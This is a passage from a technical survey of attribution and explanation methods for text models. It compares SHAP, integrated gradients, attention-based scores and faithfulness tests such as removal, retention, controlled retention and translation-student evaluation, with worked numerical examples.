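A feature's actual effect was measured as the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" when the feature's activation at the last token was increased. The table gives the rank correlation between the attribution scores and these effects across the 116 features. The first column of figures is calculated without signs, while the second includes them and so also reflects whether the scores give the correct direction of the effect.

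| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe's weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The correlations of 0.256, 0.278, 0.279 and 0.410 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Even the highest correlation for size, 0.279, is modest and accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks. The three attribution methods for the hidden-layer probe agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement is little evidence that they identify real effects.

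The failure on direction probably comes from averaging signed scores, at least for the linear probe. For one review, SHAP gives feature $j$ the score $w_j (x_j - \mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ is the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ is its average activation over 100 background reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these scores over 2,000 other reviews from the same dataset. The feature's average activation over those reviews should be close to $\mu_j$, so the sign of the average score depends largely on chance. For example, if the weight is 2 and the average activation is 0.50 over the 2,000 reviews and 0.52 over the background reviews, the average score is −0.04, even though the feature counts in favour of a positive verdict. The weight keeps the correct sign, and it predicted direction best.

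Local explanations use scores for individual reviews, which avoid this problem. In a further test on 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off and compared the effects with each review's own SHAP scores. Among active features, the average correlations were positive but weak. For direction, they were 0.144 with the linear probe and 0.094 with the other. For size, they were 0.202 and 0.077.

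The low correlations don't necessarily mean that SHAP described the probes badly, because the effects were measured in GPT-2, not in the probes. A probe learns which features distinguish positive from negative reviews, and GPT-2 may not use all of them when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". Using SHAP to attribute GPT-2's preference between the two words to the features would be a fairer test.

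Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should change particular features. When they added a clause with clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, it did so only 52% of the time, little better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Feature scores may therefore be better at explaining the effect of a word that is present than the effect of one that is missing.

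### From features back to the input

An explanation still has to connect a named feature to the input. The feature's position is a poor guide to which part of the input activated it, because attention moves information between positions. For image models, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) pairs each internal vector with its instance-specific effective receptive field, a map of how much each part of one image contributed to that vector. A feature may be active over a patch of sky because of a bird elsewhere in the image, and the map should highlight the bird.

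For convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues build these maps layer by layer. If a vector $v$ is the sum of contributions $\hat{v}_i$ from the layer below, each contribution gets the share

$$\mu_i = \frac{\hat{v}_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) add up to (3, 4), and their shares are 9/25 and 16/25, or 0.36 and 0.64. The map for $v$ is the sum of the maps from the layer below, each multiplied by its share.

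For vision transformers, they use AttnLRP, which gives a separate attribution for each coordinate of a patch's vector. To get one score per patch, they take the norm of these attributions. The norm is the same whether a coordinate's attribution is 3 or −3, so a patch that suppresses a feature can look like one that activates it.

The same approach could connect features to words in a text model. Suppose a feature for disappointment adds 2 to the score for a negative review, and attribution assigns 70% of its activation to "not" and 30% to "worth". Then "not" contributes 1.4 to the score and "worth" contributes 0.6. This requires no text decoder or altered text, but errors in the feature's name, its score or its link to the words would affect the explanation. Attributing the feature to words also involves passing through the attention layers again, so the constant-weight rule and AttnLRP could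 assign the same feature to different words.

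## How can rival explanations be tested?

When methods disagree about which words matter, nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, usually by changing the text and recording how the model's output changes.

### Four tests on one sentence

Suppose a classifier gives "slow but charming film" a probability of 0.80 of being positive. Explanation A ranks the words "charming", "but", "film", "slow", and explanation B ranks them "film", "charming", "but", "slow". A removal test deletes the words in each order:

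| Words removed | Text left by A | Output | Text left by B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slow but charming film | 0.80 | slow but charming film | 0.80 |
| 1 | slow but film | 0.20 | slow but charming | 0.78 |
| 2 | slow film | 0.20 | slow but | 0.18 |
| 3 | slow | 0.15 | slow | 0.15 |

The average output after the three removals is 0.18 for A and 0.37 for B, so A does better on this test. This shows that deleting A's top word affects the output. It is weak evidence about the rest of the ranking, since swapping "but" and "film" in A would change the average by less than 0.01.

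A retention test keeps only the top words. If "charming" alone gives 0.90 and "film" alone gives 0.52, A does better again. A good score means the kept words are enough to produce the output, but the model may still have relied on other words when it read the whole sentence. This test measures what researchers call sufficiency, and the removal test measures what they call comprehensiveness.

Another test compares the explanation with words that people marked as reasons. Annotators would probably mark "charming", which again favours A. But a program that highlighted words from a sentiment dictionary would do equally well without running the classifier, so agreement with annotators measures plausibility. A model's accuracy does not guarantee that it relies on the same words as people do. The newsgroup classifier was accurate but relied on "Posting".

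Researchers can also plant a cause, for example by adding the meaningless token "zq" to every positive review in the training data. If the trained classifier then gives "dull film zq" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "dull film" 0.10, it relies on "zq", and a faithful explanation of the longer text must rank "zq" first. The comparison without "zq" is essential because a model may not learn the rule that generated its training data, as Leemann and colleagues found with repeated words. The hidden instructions that ContextCite located were also planted causes. Success shows that a method can find planted causes, which are typically single strong tokens, but natural causes may be weaker and spread over many words.

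### Broken texts and self-chosen neighbours

The most common objection to removal tests is that texts with missing words are unlike the training data. In the example, the output of 0.20 for "slow but film" might reflect the broken grammar as well as the missing praise.

One response is to train a new model on the altered texts, so that they are no longer unusual. The result then measures how useful the removed words were to the new model, which may differ from the one that needs explaining. Another response is to fill the gap with a plausible word, but a filler such as "lovely" would hide the importance of "charming", the same drawback as filling in "York" after "New". Every method faces the same kind of damage, but this helps only a little because different rankings produce different broken texts, as the table shows.

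Surrogate methods have a different weakness, which is that each method measures how closely its simple model fits the network on neighbours it generated itself. Suppose surrogate A has an average error of 0.01 on its own neighbours and 0.20 on B's, while B has an error of 0.05 on its own and 0.03 on A's. The figures normally reported would favour A, although B is reasonably accurate on both sets. A good fit on a method's own neighbours is still a minimum requirement, since a surrogate without it fails to match the network even on the texts it was trained on. LioNets and xSPELLS both meet this requirement.

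### Controlling how much text is kept

Zhao and Shan proposed a softer form of the removal and retention tests in 2024. It treats each token's score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as a probability. The retention test keeps token $i$'s embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The removal test keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$. Both then compare the model's next-token probabilities $p$ for the original text with the probabilities $p'$ for the altered text, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

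$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\right)^2}$$

If $D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the scores are

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Higher scores are better in both the retention test and the removal test. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can raise its scores by giving every token a higher number $s_i$. The expected number of kept tokens is the sum of the $s_i$, so higher numbers keep more text in the retention test and destroy more in the removal test.

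Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives "charming" 0.9 and the other three words 0.1 each, while another gives "charming" 0.9 and the others 0.7 each. On average, the first method keeps 1.2 words and the second keeps 3. With a target of one half, both keep two of the four words on average. The first method's scores become 0.95 for "charming" and 0.35 for each of the others ($\alpha \approx 0.46$), and the second method's become 0.77 and 0.41 ($\alpha \approx 2.5$). The first method now keeps the important word more often, which the original test could not show. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

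They tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The table shows results on IMDB reviews for six of the methods they tested. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention scores. Value Zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero, leaves the keys and queries unchanged, and measures how much the vectors at other positions change. The columns without control are for Llama. The last column gives each method's retention rank among these six for both models, with the better rank first.

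| Method | Words kept without control | Retention score without control | Rank without control | Ranks with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 1 | 3, 4 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 2 | 6, 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 3 | 4, 5 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 4 | 3, 5 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 5 | 1, 2 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 6 | 1, 2 |

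Random scores beat every established method in the table when the control was left out, because they kept the most words. Once the control was added, random scores came last for both models, and the two methods that had been at the bottom moved to the top.

The controlled removal test is less convincing. On SST-2, random scores ranked first among nine methods with one model and second with the other. Averaged over five datasets, random scores also beat attention and Value Zeroing with one of the models. Grad-ELLM had the best average removal score on both models, but Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers it combines for each dataset and model, using the same kind of score. They did not tune the other methods this way.

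Controlling the number of words also doesn't answer the broken-text objection. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with some embeddings set to zero may still differ from natural text. They find that attribution methods beat random scores only when the target is above about one half. That could mean the models need a lot of context, or that the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Because all scores must lie between 0 and 1, a method also gets no credit in this test for identifying a word as evidence against the output.

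A second version of the test kept the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text. This distinction is useful for choosing between backward rules because the constant-weight rule describes what tokens contribute through fixed weights. The frozen version tests that description directly, whereas the ordinary version also includes the effect of changes in the attention weights. The comparison included neither the constant-weight rule nor AttnLRP.

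### When the task changes the ranking

Huang and Chan also removed whole tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time over 20 steps, and measured how often the model's answer flipped. A higher flip rate is better. BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions, each about a passage.

| Method | Llama, IMDB | Mistral, IMDB | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.272 | 0.239 | 0.278 |
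| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.258 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.296 | 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.285 | 0.281 |
| Random order | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.229 | 0.234 |

Attention and Value Zeroing do better than the gradient methods on IMDB film reviews and worse on BoolQ. This reversal appears in both models, and also when tokens are restored instead of removed, so the task is probably the cause. Results on SST-2 follow the same pattern as those on IMDB.

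The verdict on an attribution method can also depend on which test is used. On IMDB, integrated gradients does worse than a random order when tokens are removed but clearly better than random when they are restored, even though the scores and the model are the same in both tests.

### Giving the explanation to a student

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether an explanation helps another model translate. They took a trained translation model, the teacher, and mapped how much each source word contributed to each word of the translation. They then trained a new transformer, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs and built these maps into its attention, either in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, or in the cross-attention, which connects the translation to the source. Before the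 softmax, they added the maps to the attention scores, multiplied or averaged the two, or replaced the scores with the maps. If a map captures how the teacher connects input and output, the student should translate better with it.

The table gives results for German to English with multiplication, which usually worked best. The teachers are Marian-MT and mBART. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In the third column of figures, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation instead of a human one, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

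| Map | Marian-MT, encoder | mBART, encoder | Marian-MT, teacher's output | Marian-MT, cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 | 25.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 25.6 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 | 24.7 |
| Gradient × input, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 | 28.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, embeddings | 33.7 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 26.1 |
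| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 | 21.8 |

GradientSHAP estimates Shapley-style scores by averaging gradients over random starting points. The encoder result fell to 23.0 with random maps and to 21.6 with near-diagonal maps, so the gains depend on maps that contain real information.

The teacher's maps depend on the correct translation, and the student receives them even at test time, so they can leak information about the answer. A map has one column for each word of the translation, and a column that peaks at the third source word shows that the translated word probably has that word's meaning. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the scores only as relative indicators. A comparison with random maps doesn't rule out the leak, because random maps contain nothing about the translation. A stronger control would use word alignments from separate software. If those helped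 as much as attention did, that would show that a map can raise the student's score by revealing information about the translation, whether or not it describes the teacher.

The cross-attention results strengthen this doubt. Cross-attention is the natural place for a map between source and translation, yet attention and Value Zeroing lower the score there, while gradient × input from the last encoder layer and integrated gradients do better. From Arabic to English, attention maps reduced BLEU from 40.7 to 26.3. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the student's translation diverges from the word sequence for which the teacher made the map. They also suspect that the encoder benefits from receiving information about the whole translation in advance.

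The test may favour maps that resemble attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to predict the maps. The better it predicted a map's three highest-scoring source words, the more that map improved the student's BLEU, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. The ranking also depends partly on the teacher. mBART's attention gives its highest weights to the last source token, and its attention maps made German translation slightly worse under every operation except multiplication. The layer matters too. With Marian-MT, gradient × input gained four points when it was computed at the last encoder layer instead of the embeddings.

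### A conflict over integrated gradients

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on one DistilBERT classifier for SST-2. Integrated gradients consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Rollout was fast but often gave high scores to punctuation and the classification token. SHAP's scores were noisier and changed with the background data. Kancharla recommends integrated gradients for practical use.

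This comparison contains no removal or retention scores. It counts an explanation as faithful if the highlighted tokens plausibly influence the prediction, which is close to the definition of plausibility. It is also easier for integrated gradients to be stable on the same input, because it repeats the same calculation every time if the baseline and number of steps are fixed, whereas KernelSHAP draws random samples. Stability doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

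On SST-2 with Llama, last-layer attention scores better than integrated gradients in Huang and Chan's removal test, 0.331 to 0.282. The two studies used different models, different ways of reading attention and different criteria, so their conflicting results can't be traced to a single cause. The difference in criteria probably explains much of the conflict. A map that highlights punctuation looks wrong to a reader, even though a transformer can gather information at the position of a comma.

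### What complete and linear attributions cannot show

Some conflicts between methods would remain even with perfect tests. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can tell us how a model behaves near an input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output. They proved a negative result for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

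$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also requires that the possible models include functions that behave in either of the ways in question near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the question concerns.

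Under these premises, the sensitivity and specificity of any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour near $x$ add up to at most 1. Sensitivity here is the probability of correctly identifying the first kind, and specificity is the probability of correctly identifying the second, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

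For example, if a model has one feature, with input 1 and baseline 0, completeness alone fixes that feature's score at $f(1) - f(0)$.

- If $f(x) = x$, the score is 1, and raising the input raises the output.
- If $f$ climbs from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls by 1 per unit, $f(1)$ is also 1. The score is again 1, but raising the input lowers the output.
- If $f(x) = x$ between 0.8 and 1.2 but $f(0) = 1$, the score is 0, although raising the input raises the output.

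The score depends on the model's behavior at the baseline, even though the question is only about its behavior near 1. Linearity extends this argument to models with many features, because we can apply such a curve to one feature and leave the others out.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods fail outside these worst cases. For models of the form $f(x) = a x^n - x$ with a random $a$, they show that under certain baselines the sign of any complete and linear score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks, none of them transformers, on each of eight tabular or image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether a feature should go up or down and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much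 better than chance on images.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient doesn't depend on a baseline. The gradient's size reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. It may not do so for larger changes, and replacing a word is usually a large change.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and Shapley values, which both satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. The theorem doesn't cover gradient × input, the constant-weight rule, AttnLRP, attention weights, LIME, SLALOM, ContextCite, LioNets or CA-LIG, because their scores don't add up to the difference from an arbitrary baseline. These methods can still be unreliable even though the theorem doesn't cover them.

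Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result for continuous inputs, which suits integrated gradients on embeddings, and they expect it to hold for discrete inputs with more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so the result may not apply. Shapley values can still mislead in that case. In the earlier two-token head, the smaller token has a positive Shapley value, yet deleting it raises the output.

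Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. To learn whether a word matters, one would replace it in various ways and measure how much the output varies.

### A test for latent decoders

An explainer such as LioNets can face the same kind of direct check. Its surrogate's coefficients predict how specific edits would change the output. Someone other than the method should choose the edits, record the predictions and only then run the transformer. Suppose a classifier gives "the soup was bland" a probability of 0.20 of being positive, and the surrogate has coefficients of −0.30 for "bland", +0.30 for "tasty", +0.05 for replacing "was" with "wasn't" and zero for the rest:

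| Edit | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "bland" with "tasty" | +0.60 | +0.65 |
| Delete "bland" | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Replace "soup" with "waiter" | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Replace "was" with "wasn't" | +0.05 | +0.40 |

The surrogate's average error is 0.12, compared with 0.33 for always predicting no change, so it captures some of the classifier's behaviour. But it fails on negation, which a sum of separate word scores can't represent. A fit measured on decoded neighbours would miss this failure if the decoder never produced "wasn't".

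Earlier evaluations contain parts of this test. Cai and colleagues did not compare the drop in confidence after their edits with a predicted drop. Leemann and colleagues compared predicted with actual changes, but only for deletions. Fluent replacements would also reduce the problem of broken texts.

Researchers could test whether the latent space helps by fitting one surrogate to decoded neighbours and another to the same number of ordinary edited texts, then testing both on the same new edits. If the surrogate fitted to decoded neighbours predicts no better, the decoder has added computation without improving the explanation.
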